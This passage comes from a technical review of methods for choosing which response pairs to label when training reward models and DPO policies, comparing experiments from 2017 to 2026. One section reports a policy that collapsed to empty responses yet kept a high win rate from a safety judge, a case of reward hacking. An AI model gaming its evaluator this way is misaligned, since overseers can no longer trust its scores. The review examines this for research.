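The paper measured success on 2,000 test prompts with 500 responses each. One measure was the rank correlation between the small network's ordering of the 500 responses and the labeller's. The other was best-of-500 sampling, in which the network picked one response and the labeller scored it. Both versions of D-optimal design did better than the other six rules on both datasets, and their results varied less between runs. The paper reports these results as learning curves and does not state how many labels the rules save.

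The same reward model supplied the labels and evaluated the result, so the experiment measures how quickly a small network learns to reproduce another model's scores. Those scores may correspond poorly to people's preferences among the responses that the rule selects.

### Smaller batches

D-optimal design worked better with small batches than with large ones, while batch size had no clear effect on the other rules. One likely reason is that D-optimal design relies on the current model's predictions, which are poor at first. Suppose a feature has a true weight of 1 but the model's current estimate is 0.5. For a pair whose responses differ by 4 on that feature, the estimated weight gives $p = 0.88$ and an information of 1.68, but the true weight gives an information of only 0.28. Someone who buys 1,000 labels at once may spend many of them on such pairs, but someone who buys 125 at a time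 can correct the estimate before buying more.

Retraining the small network on 10,000 labels takes only a few minutes, but collecting labels from people takes longer. A vendor that delivers labels weekly, as in the contract Lambert describes, would need eight weeks to supply 1,000 labels in batches of 125. Frequent retraining is better suited to products, where users' choices arrive continuously. Shen and colleagues suggest using their rule there because it is fast enough to choose pairs in real time.

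### Comparing responses to different prompts

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response to a prompt a reward, so in principle a labeller can compare responses to different prompts. For example, a labeller might have to decide whether a refusal to explain lock-picking is more harmless than an answer about mixing cleaning products. The 5,000 responses in one round form about 12.5 million such pairs (the paper gives 25 million, apparently counting each pair in both orders). The experiment again drew 20,000 candidate pairs from these.

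Comparing responses to different prompts improved efficiency for all eight rules in most settings, and D-optimal design again did best. The entropy rule gained the most, which Fisher information may explain. Two responses to the same prompt often tie because they are nearly identical, so their feature difference is small and comparing them adds little information, while tied responses to different prompts can differ in many features.

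This result may not carry over to human labellers. A reward model scores every response anyway, so comparing responses across prompts takes no extra work, but people would have to judge two unrelated conversations on one scale. Reward models may lack such a scale too, since training on pairs that share a prompt does not determine how scores compare across prompts. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the reward may change so sharply between prompts that what the model learns on one does not help on the next.

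### Targeting near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design pursues the wrong goal because it tries to estimate the weights precisely, whereas a reward model mainly needs to order the two responses in each pair correctly. Suppose the model estimates a reward gap of 3 on one pair, give or take 2, and a gap of 0.2 on another, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but the gap is almost certainly positive, so the order is already clear. On the second pair, the model could still be wrong about which response is better.

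Their rule selects the pair with the largest value of

$$D_i - \lvert \hat g_i \rvert ,$$

where $\hat g_i$ is the estimated gap and $D_i$ is the margin of error, which is proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta_i^\top \mathcal{I}^{-1} \Delta_i}$. The score is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. A positive score means that the range of plausible gaps includes zero. The entropy rule also looks for small gaps but ignores the margin of error, so it can keep selecting a near-tie whose order the model already knows.

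An example in the paper shows how large the advantage can be. There are $d$ pairs, each depending on its own feature. One pair has a small true gap $\epsilon$, and the rest have a true gap of 1. A rule that always labels the pair with the widest margin of error spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. The new rule stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the first rule needs 10,000 labels and the new rule needs 200.

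Zhao and Jun's general bound applies to a more elaborate algorithm, which plans labels in rounds and drops a pair once its order is clear. The main term in the number of labels it needs is proportional to

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\, \max_{i}\, \frac{\Delta_i^\top\, \mathcal{I}(\lambda)^{-1}\, \Delta_i}{(w^\top \Delta_i)^2} ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of labels that each pair receives and $\mathcal{I}(\lambda)$ is the resulting information per label. The numerator is the variance of the estimated gap and the denominator is the square of the true gap, so halving the smallest gap can quadruple the labels required. The paper also proves that any reliable method needs a number of labels proportional to $\rho^*$, provided the true gaps are bounded. The constant shrinks as the largest gap grows, from about 1.6 for a largest gap of 1 to 0.14 for a largest gap of 4.

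The bound is more useful for comparing strategies than for deciding how many labels to collect. For 100 pairs and 15 features, the theoretical algorithm's warm-up phase alone would take several million labels, while the version Zhao and Jun ran used 75. The algorithm also requires many independent labels for the same pair, but most preference datasets have only one. Its goal is debatable too, because putting every pair in the right order means using most of the labels on responses that are almost equally good, where a mistake matters least.

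The paper describes its guarantee as the first for this problem that adapts to how hard the particular pairs are. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* already had a bound that depends on a reward gap $\Delta$, of order $d^2/\Delta^2$ queries, where $d$ is the number of features. However, it aimed to choose good responses while learning rather than to order every pair in a pool.

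Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on the human labels in Anthropic's data, with 50 labels per round and 50 runs. They trained only a linear layer on fixed embeddings from Gemma 2. The rule gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs than random selection, an entropy-like rule, D-optimal design and two other methods. D-optimal design started well and then improved slowly. They attribute this to the method not using the labels. But their formula for it includes the current weight estimates, which depend on the labels, so either the explanation is wrong or the experiment used a different formula.

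They also had each reward model choose the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The new rule did better than all five alternatives at three label budgets. Its lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller leads, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a similar advantage outside language modelling. In its simulation, reducing preference errors to 10% took 958 comparisons with random selection, 563 with mutual information, and 413 with a rule that combined mutual information with closeness to the 50% boundary.

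### ActiveDPO: information about the policy itself

The methods so far choose labels for a reward model. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, choose them for a policy that trains with DPO, so there is no last layer that outputs a reward. They replace the features with the gradient of the policy's implicit reward, $\nabla r(x,y)$, which describes how the reward would change if each parameter changed slightly. The rule selects the pair with the largest

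$$\big\lVert \nabla r(x,y_1) - \nabla r(x,y_2) \big\rVert_{V^{-1}}, \qquad \lVert u \rVert_{V^{-1}} = \sqrt{u^\top V^{-1} u},$$

where $V$ adds up the outer products of the gradient differences for all pairs selected so far. If the reward is linear in fixed features, the gradient is simply the list of features. The rule then resembles the design-matrix rule with a memory of earlier choices, and like that rule it leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$.

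A full gradient has as many entries as the policy has parameters, so Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for a small set of added parameters and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also scale all gradients to the same length so that the length of a response does not affect the choice. This scaling clearly helped on one of their two datasets, but their explanation for it is inconsistent, since they say in one place that longer responses have smaller gradients and in another that they have larger ones.

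In each round, the policy generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 3,000 pairs. The rule chose 50 of these pairs, a reward model labelled them, and the policy trained on them with DPO. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering questions from the WebGPT dataset, and the models were Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B. Policies trained with ActiveDPO generally received the highest average reward, though on one of the tasks Llama-2 scored about the same with ActiveDPO as with the other methods. As in the D-optimal experiment, the reward model that labelled the pairs also scored the trained policies.

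The comparison was not entirely even. Lin and colleagues write that only the selection rule differs between methods, but they note in a footnote that one competitor, APO, kept its original responses while the others generated new ones each round. Another competitor, which partly favours wide reward gaps, started well on Llama-2 but later fell below random selection. They suggest that wide predicted gaps are often wrong early on, so the labels correct the model, but are usually right later, so the labels add little.

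They also tested whether different models need different labels. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two separate sets of good answers and then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. This was a small test on one model, but it suggests that pairs selected for one policy may be a poor choice for another. That matters for public datasets that many developers reuse.

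Computing gradients for thousands of responses takes much more computation than selecting pairs at random. Lin and colleagues argue that human labels cost more than this extra computation. The argument is weaker when a judge model supplies labels for less than a cent each, since labelling all 3,000 pairs would then cost under $30.

### Frozen features and simulated labels

The three experiments leave out different parts of preference fine-tuning.

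| Study | What training changes | Who labels the pairs | What the study measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | A small network on frozen embeddings | A reward model | Ranking of responses, best-of-500 |
| Zhao and Jun | One linear layer on frozen embeddings | People | Accuracy on held-out pairs, best-of-8 |
| Lin and colleagues | The policy | A reward model | Reward of the policy's responses |

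Developers usually train all the layers of a reward model, so a label changes the features as well as the last layer's weights. The Fisher information of the last layer therefore measures only part of what the model can learn from the label. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are for deep networks. ActiveDPO includes earlier layers, but the theorem behind it applies to very wide, fully connected networks, and no one has proved it for the transformers that language models use. A linear reward may also be too simple. In the simulation from *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, a linear reward model stopped improving before its error fell to 10%, while a more flexible one kept improving with the same selection rule.

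Using simulated rather than human labels matters most when two responses are nearly tied. A reward model that always marks the higher-scoring response labels a pair the same way each time, however small the gap in scores. People disagree with each other about near-ties, and sometimes with themselves, so a rule that performs well with simulated labels could spend much of a real labelling budget on noise. Zhao and Jun's accuracy results are useful here because they come from human labels.

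None of the three studies uses reinforcement learning to fine-tune a policy against the reward model it trains. Best-of-N sampling comes closest, but it only chooses among responses from an unchanged policy. Zhao and Jun describe the effect of reward-model accuracy on the fine-tuned policy as an open question.

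## Choosing pairs while the model trains: a tenfold saving and a null result

Two experiments from spring 2026 selected pairs during fine-tuning, so each batch of labels changed the policy that generated the next responses. In March, a team at Google DeepMind chose pairs on which an ensemble of reward estimates disagreed, and matched the results of 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. In April, a team from universities in South Korea and Canada chose pairs on which the policy was most confident. They found no consistent advantage over random pairs, and selection took about 20 times as long per cycle. Earlier tests of both rules had mixed results.

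### Ensemble disagreement since 2017

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced ensemble disagreement to preference learning, using simulated robots and Atari games. People watched two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which behaviour was better. Three reward predictors, each trained on a different random resample of the labels, estimated the chance that a person would prefer the first clip. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three estimates varied most.

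Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of their method one at a time, using each task's true reward to supply the labels. On some tasks, choosing pairs at random worked better than their selection rule, which they call a crude approximation. Collecting all the labels at the start of training worked poorly. In the game Pong, a policy trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. Its reward predictor had learned only from early play, which covered only part of the goal. These tests gave stronger support for collecting labels throughout training than for the selection rule. *LEMUR* (2026), a study of simulated control tasks, also found only a modest gain from selecting the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large, and found that clip length mattered more.

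In the first test on language, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* found that selecting the pair with the most ensemble disagreement did not significantly beat random selection, and neither did two other rules. The experiment used human labels on summaries of Reddit posts and a reward model with 417 million parameters. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 labelled pairs at random and revealed the label of the one it selected, up to a total of 4,096 labels. The weak link between disagreement and error, mentioned in the background section, helps explain the result. The rank correlation was 0.25 with 3 ensemble members and 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

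*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) had more success with a wider choice of responses. Gemini Nano, a small Google model that stayed fixed throughout, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of ten small networks helped choose two of them for labelling. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the human labeller. The team measured progress by having the reward model trained on these labels pick the best of 100 new responses.

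Selecting the pair with the most disagreement worked very well at first but later fell far behind a rule called double Thompson sampling. This rule draws one of the ten networks at random and takes the response it scores highest, then draws again until it finds a network with a different top response. Each response in the pair is therefore the best under some plausible estimate of the reward. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the level that random pairs reached with 30,000. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the disagreement rule wastes labels on responses already known to be poor. The networks may disagree about which of two bad responses is worse, but labelling that pair does not help find a good one.

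### Active preference learning with DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to build an ensemble from, so *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses the policy's implicit rewards instead. In each round, the policy generates two responses to each of a few thousand prompts, and the method selects the 128 pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward.

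The policy is most certain about these pairs, but they can be useful because DPO makes its largest corrections when a confident prediction is wrong. Muldrew and colleagues expected many such errors early in training, and they found many among the selected pairs, which the policy had confidently ranked in the wrong order. A second version of the rule first narrows the prompts to those for which the policy's entropy over responses is highest. The previous section's entropy rule uses the entropy of the label instead.

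The experiments tested both versions on two older models with about 800 million parameters each. One completed film reviews in a positive tone, and the other summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and judged the results. The table gives win rates averaged over nine runs, against the starting model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts.

| Task | Labels | Random pairs | Widest gap | High-entropy prompts, then widest gap |
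|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

On film reviews, the combined rule reached 89% with 512 labels, slightly more than random selection did with 768, so it saved about a third of the labels. The widest-gap rule could not have helped in the first round, because every implicit reward starts at zero and all the gaps are therefore equal.

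After each round, Muldrew and colleagues reset the policy to its starting point and retrained it on all the labels collected so far. This kept the comparison between rules well controlled, but it would take a lot of compute with a large model.

### The DeepMind experiment

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models. Their 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics, science and other topics. The labels came from a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences. The simulator scored both responses, converted the difference in reward into a Bradley-Terry probability and drew the label at random with that probability, so its labels were noisy, as people's are.

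Each round of the method has four steps:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, 100 reward heads, which are small networks on top of one shared language model, predict the winner of each of the 120 possible pairs. The simulator labels the pair on which their predictions vary most.
3. The 64 new labels update the reward model and its heads.
4. The policy trains on the reward model's predictions, and the updated policy writes the responses for the next round.

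With $z$ as the number of a head and $p_z$ as its prediction, the rule in step 2 selects the pair of responses $y, y'$ to prompt $x$ with the largest value of

$$\mathrm{Var}_z\big[\,p_z(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big].$$

This is the epistemic part of the variance from the background section, and it can distinguish pairs that entropy cannot. If three heads predict 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 on one pair, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on another, the mean is 0.5 for both, but the variance is 0 for the first and 0.11 for the second. The entropy rule can even choose the worse pair. If the predictions on the second pair were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, their mean would be 0.6, and the rule would choose the first pair, on which the heads agree.

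The heads must also disagree in the right places, which the 2022 ensemble often failed to do. Each of the DeepMind heads adds the outputs of two networks, one with fixed random weights and one that is trained. The fixed networks keep the heads' predictions apart where labels are scarce, while the trained networks learn to cancel out the differences where labels are plentiful. However, all the heads share the same underlying language model, so they can share its mistakes.

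Asghari and colleagues illustrate the rule with a prompt that asks whether a remark about water in lettuce and cucumbers is positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." The heads in this example had not yet trained on any labels. At that stage, they can disagree only because the shared language model represents the two responses differently, so the rule mostly selects dissimilar responses. Asghari and colleagues do not report testing a simpler rule that always picks the two most dissimilar responses, which might achieve some of the same gain without any estimate of uncertainty.

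### How one label trains the policy several times

In step 4, the policy changes the probability of a response $y$ in proportion to

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon ,$$

where $p$ is the reward model's prediction and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent versions. If $p$ is 0.8 and there is no nudge, the signal is 0.3 for the likely winner and −0.3 for the likely loser. A nudge of 0.05, chosen here for illustration, changes these to 0.35 and −0.25. Without the nudge, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. A lower learning rate only delayed the collapse, and it reduced the final win rate.

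The policy also trains on pairs that the simulator never labels. In each round, it trains on the labelled pair for each of the 64 prompts and on a second pair, the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. It then writes 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts and trains on two pairs for each. The policy therefore trains on 256 pairs per round, using 64 labels.

### Separating the two sources of the gain

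The experiment compares four methods, which differ in when the policy changes and how they choose pairs.

| Method | When the policy that writes the responses changes | Pairs sent for labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Only after all the labels are in | Random |
| Periodic | After every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | After every batch of 64 labels | Random pair from 16 responses |
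| Information-directed exploration | After every batch of 64 labels | Pair with the most disagreement among the heads |

Asghari and colleagues measured the win rate against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. Exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline training with 200,000. This tenfold saving combines the effects of frequent policy updates and better pair selection. The periodic and online methods, which select pairs at random, also did much better than offline training, and exploration improved on both. The paper plots a curve for each method but quantifies only exploration's saving over offline training, so it does not state how many labels selection saves by itself.

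The online method's gain over the offline method does not come only from more frequent updates, because the online method also trains the policy on its highest- and lowest-scoring responses, whereas the offline method uses random pairs. Comparing online training with and without exploration better isolates the effect of pair selection. Adding exploration also replaces the reward model's linear output layer with a small network, but Asghari and colleagues found that this change did not help the other methods. Training the 100 extra heads also leaves the shared language model unchanged, so most of the gain from exploration probably comes from selecting better pairs.

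In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds, with the updated policy writing new responses in each. With ordinary DPO, the win rate on held-out prompts rose from 62.4% after the first round to 72.5% after the third. Their own method, which does not select pairs for labelling, adds a bonus to the DPO objective that makes the policy slower to move away from a response when earlier comparisons provide little evidence about similar responses.

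The bonus raised the final win rate by 1.6 points, to 74.1%. Two more rounds had added about 10 points, but they also brought in more labels, which may explain some of that gain alongside the fresh responses. The bonus helped more on AlpacaEval 2, where it raised the score from 36.1 to 41.6.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels with their method would match a billion labels with offline training, a 1,000-fold saving. This is an extrapolation, as no one has trained a policy on a billion preference labels. They fitted the same type of curve to the win rates of both methods:

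$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The win rate is 50% when $n = a$, and each doubling of the labels multiplies the share of losses by $2^{-b}$. The projected saving keeps growing because $b$ is larger for exploration than for offline training.

On these curves, the reported savings imply that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline training. The exploration budget grows 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million labels, while the matching offline budget grows 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to a billion. If the ratio of the two $b$ values were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold. A modest error in the fit would therefore change the projected saving several-fold, and the offline curve has to be extrapolated to 5,000 times the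 label count of its last data point.

The formula also assumes that the win rate keeps approaching 100%, but in the 2024 experiment every method's win rate appeared to level off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reward model. With the larger 2026 model, the win rate may level off later, but the formula cannot predict when.

The tenfold and thousandfold figures both depend on one simulator, which labelled the pairs and judged the results, as in the D-optimal and ActiveDPO experiments. If the simulator overrates confident wording, for example, the win rate will rise as the model learns this bias, even if its answers are no better. Asghari and colleagues report no results from people, a second judge or capability benchmarks.

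### Random pairs under online DPO

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) updated the policy during training in both arms of their experiment and varied only the selection method. Their active method follows the combined rule from 2024, picking the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the widest implicit reward gap.

Oh and colleagues trained four policies with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, using LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Each policy was trained for 625 steps with three random seeds. They used 10,000 examples for each of three goals: harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following. The judges included an older, weak reward model based on DeBERTa, a safety model called Beaver, the strong open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, and three sizes of GPT-5. In each run, the same judge supplied the labels and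 the win rate, but they also tracked accuracy on seven capability benchmarks.

The table shows 5 of their 27 combinations of goal, judge and policy.

| Goal | Judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Change in accuracy, random | Change in accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
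| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | +1.2 | +0.3 |
| Harmlessness | Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations. Oh and colleagues describe this as little or no benefit from active selection, but active selection did clearly worse with the strongest judges, losing all six comparisons that used a GPT-5 model. With GPT-5 itself as the judge, Qwen2.5-7B had a 49.0% win rate after active selection, no better than before training.

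Active selection was also slow. Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. Most of the extra time goes into generating candidate responses and calculating their scores. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, it costs about 14 cents per cycle, so, as with ActiveDPO, it matters mainly when a judge model supplies the labels. Selection added less computation in the DeepMind experiment, because the online method with random pairs also generated 16 responses per prompt, and the extra heads increased the number of parameters by less than 5%.

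### Fewer collapses, on thin evidence

Active selection most clearly helped Gemma-2B on harmlessness. With random pairs, the model's benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under the Beaver judge and 12.4 points under DeBERTa. With active selection, it rose by 0.1 points under Beaver and fell by 0.4 points under DeBERTa.

Each of these averages comes from three runs, and the standard deviations for random pairs are 15.9 and 14.1 points, roughly what one very bad run out of three would produce. Across all 27 combinations, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six with random pairs and in three with active selection. In one of the three with active selection (Llama-3.2-3B on general instructions, with DeBERTa as the judge), random pairs caused no such fall. Active selection may make training more stable, but a few extra runs could change that conclusion.

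One of the collapses shows how misleading a win rate can be. When Gemma-2B trained with the Beaver judge, its average response shrank from 206 characters to zero. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. An empty response cannot contain anything harmful, so a safety judge may prefer it to a risky answer. The DeepMind experiment has no independent measure that would reveal a similar failure. Its sample responses are coherent, so a collapse this extreme is unlikely, but a milder loss of ability could go unnoticed.

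### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the baselines. The tenfold saving is relative to offline training, whereas Oh and colleagues compare active selection with random pairs under online training. Their result is better compared with the smaller gain DeepMind found in going from online training to exploration. The baselines don't explain this gain, but several other differences between the experiments could.

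| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs selected | Most disagreement among 100 heads | Widest implicit reward gap, on high-entropy prompts |
| Separate reward model | Yes, updated after every batch | No |
| Policy training | Reinforcement learning | DPO with LoRA |
| Size of policy | 9 billion parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion |
| Training prompts | 200,000 | 10,000 per goal |

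The two selection rules are nearly opposites. If all 100 heads give one response a 98% chance of winning, the variance is zero and the DeepMind rule skips the pair. The widest-gap rule would rank the same pair near the top if the policy's implicit rewards favored one response as strongly. The null result is therefore not evidence against ensemble disagreement, which Oh and colleagues did not test. They list using only one active rule as a limitation.

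The widest-gap rule may also have done worse because Oh and colleagues did not reset the policy during training. Lin and colleagues suggested about a similar rule that wide predicted gaps are usually right later in training, so labels on them add little. In Muldrew and colleagues' 2024 experiment, each reset returned all the implicit rewards to zero, and every stored label then began with half of the maximum correction. This difference could explain why the rule helped in 2024 but did not improve Qwen2.5-7B in 2026. Neither paper tests that explanation, however, and Muldrew and colleagues describe their preliminary results without resets as promising.

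A pair can be informative for a separate reward model but poor training data for DPO. Suppose two responses are both wrong, and the heads disagree about which is better. Labelling the pair may improve the reward model's scores for many other responses, and the policy can then learn from the scores of better ones. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pair, so the label mainly makes one wrong response more likely relative to the other.

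Some evidence supports this explanation. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model, and their best version beat offline training but did much worse than their online method. This shows that a reward model helped in their setup, but not that selection depends on having one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reported weak results under DPO for pairs chosen for their uncertainty, so replacing the widest-gap rule with ensemble disagreement might not have changed the null result.

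Ensemble disagreement does not always work with a separate reward model, either. It failed in 2022, and its benefit faded in 2024. It may have succeeded in 2026 because the policy was changing. The fixed language model used in 2024 kept producing poor responses, and the rule kept selecting them, whereas the 2026 policy produced fewer as it improved, which left fewer wasteful pairs to choose. The 2026 experiment also used ten times as many ensemble members and chose from 16 responses instead of 100. Asghari and colleagues report no comparison with double Thompson sampling, which had beaten the disagreement rule in 2024.

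Oh and colleagues offer a different explanation, that modern language models have already learned so much that random pairs are enough to guide them. The DeepMind result counts against this as a general rule, since selection helped a policy that was larger than any of theirs and had also been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The explanation could still hold for narrower sets of prompts, such as theirs.

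The number of labels probably matters less. The DeepMind method was already far ahead of offline training at 20,000 labels, and the widest-gap rule helped with only 256 labels in 2024. Dwaracherla and colleagues did find that the percentage of labels saved grew with the amount of data, which would favour the larger experiment.

Neither team compared both rules and random selection, each with and without a separate reward model, on the same policy, prompts and budget. That comparison would distinguish most of these explanations. Both 2026 experiments also used models as labellers, so human labels could change the result. The 2022 test on Reddit summaries did use human labels, and ensemble disagreement brought no gain.

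## ActiveUltraFeedback: nine ways to pick two answers from thirty

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (ICML 2026) tests whether the pairs that are good for training a reward model are also good for DPO. Melikidze and colleagues at ETH Zurich applied nine selection rules to the same prompts and responses, then used each rule's pairs both to train a reward model and to fine-tune a policy with DPO. The rule that produced the best policy also produced the worst reward model.

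### Five steps per batch

The pipeline processes about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts in batches of 64, using the cycle outlined in the background section. The five steps are generating responses, estimating their rewards, picking a pair, labelling it and retraining. Thirty open models each generate one response to every prompt, and an ensemble estimates the rewards.

The 30 models come from 12 families and range from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so the responses vary widely in quality. None of the responses come from the policy that DPO later fine-tunes, so all the pairs are off-policy.

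The ensemble consists of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model. If $\bar r$ is the average of their rewards for a response and $s$ is the standard deviation, the lower and upper bounds are

$$\underline{r} = \bar r - \beta s, \qquad \overline{r} = \bar r + \beta s,$$

where $\beta$ is 1 or 2. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in DPO.) Because the Bradley-Terry loss ignores constants, one network could score every response five points higher than the others and still predict the same labels. The standard deviation would then be large even though the networks agreed about every pair. An extra term in the loss prevents this by keeping rewards centred on zero.

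The frozen model under the ensemble is Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, a strong public reward model. The ensemble therefore benefits from the many preference labels used to train that model, but the study's label counts don't include them. A developer working in a specialised field or a less common language may have no such model to start from.

The judge, Qwen3-235B, rates each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The pipeline uses the probabilities the judge assigns to the five numbers, so a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 gives a rating of 4.4. In each pair, the response with the higher average over the four qualities becomes the chosen one. With whole-number ratings, 14.7% of pairs tied. Letting the judge reason before rating lowered its agreement with existing labels from 76.7% to 73.5%, because the judge then usually put nearly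 all the probability on a single number.

### The pair each rule would choose

Suppose that a prompt has only four responses, with these made-up estimates:

| Response | Estimated reward | Margin of error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.3 | −1.3 to −0.7 |

A and B are both good, D is poor, and C could be almost anything. The nine rules would choose as follows:

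| Rule | How it chooses | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draws two responses at random | Any of the six pairs |
| UltraFeedback | The judge rates four random responses, and the best one is paired with one of the other three at random | Probably A with B, C or D |
| MaxMin | The judge rates every response, and the best is paired with the worst | Probably A and D |
| DeltaQwen | Always takes the responses of Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, and treats the larger model's as chosen | Depends on which models wrote the responses |
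| InfoMax | Takes the pair whose preference probability has the widest range | C and D |
| Double Thompson sampling (DTS) | Draws a reward for each response from its range and takes the highest, then redraws until another response is highest | A and B |
| MaxMinLCB | Takes the response with the best worst-case chance against any rival, then its most dangerous rival | A and B |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | Takes the highest response in one random draw and the lowest in another | Usually A and D |
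| DeltaUCB | Takes the pair with the widest gap that the ranges allow | A and C |

InfoMax picks C and D. The gap between their rewards could be anywhere from −0.8 to 2.8, so C's chance of winning lies between 0.31 and 0.94, the widest range of any pair. DTS can only choose A and B, because C's highest possible reward is below A's lowest and only equals B's lowest.

Melikidze and colleagues designed DRTS and DeltaUCB to find pairs with a clear difference in quality. In this example, DRTS would choose A and D about 65% of the time. Its random draws sometimes replace A with B, or D with C, which adds variety. DeltaUCB uses no randomness and picks the pair with the largest gap between one response's upper bound and the other's lower bound. That pair is A and C, with a gap of 3.8, compared with 3.6 for A and D. Labeling A and C will also reduce the ensemble's uncertainty about C.

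Both rules, like DeltaQwen, draw on the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that the difference between two responses matters more for training than how good either response is.

### What dueling bandits try to achieve

InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits. In this problem, a learner repeatedly picks two items to compare and observes which one wins, with some randomness in the outcome (*Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, 2021). In the contextual version, the learner first sees a context, which here is the prompt.

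The usual aim is to minimise regret, the quality lost by not always choosing the best item. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, define it over $T$ comparisons as

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^* - \frac{r_{t,1} + r_{t,2}}{2}\right),$$

where $r_t^*$ is the reward of the best available item and the other two rewards are those of the items compared. If the estimates in the example are correct, comparing A with B adds 0.1 to the regret, A with D adds 1.5, and C with D adds 2.5. Comparing A with itself would add nothing, although the result would be a coin toss.

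This measure suits a search engine that tests two rankings on real users, since every poor ranking inconveniences them. Poor responses in a training set don't inconvenience users, and the policy may need to learn to avoid them. An algorithm with low regret will increasingly compare good responses with each other, which leaves little difference for DPO to learn from.

The study's InfoMax also differs from the rule that Saha and Gopalan proposed, which first discards every item that seems unable to beat all the others, then picks the most uncertain pair among those left. In the example, their rule would discard C and D and compare A with B. Without this filter, InfoMax uses labels on weak responses, so its results don't test the original method.

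The theoretical guarantee for DTS doesn't apply well here either. According to *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), its expected regret grows only with the square of the number of items times the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That result is for repeated comparisons among the same items, whereas here each prompt has 30 new responses and receives one label.

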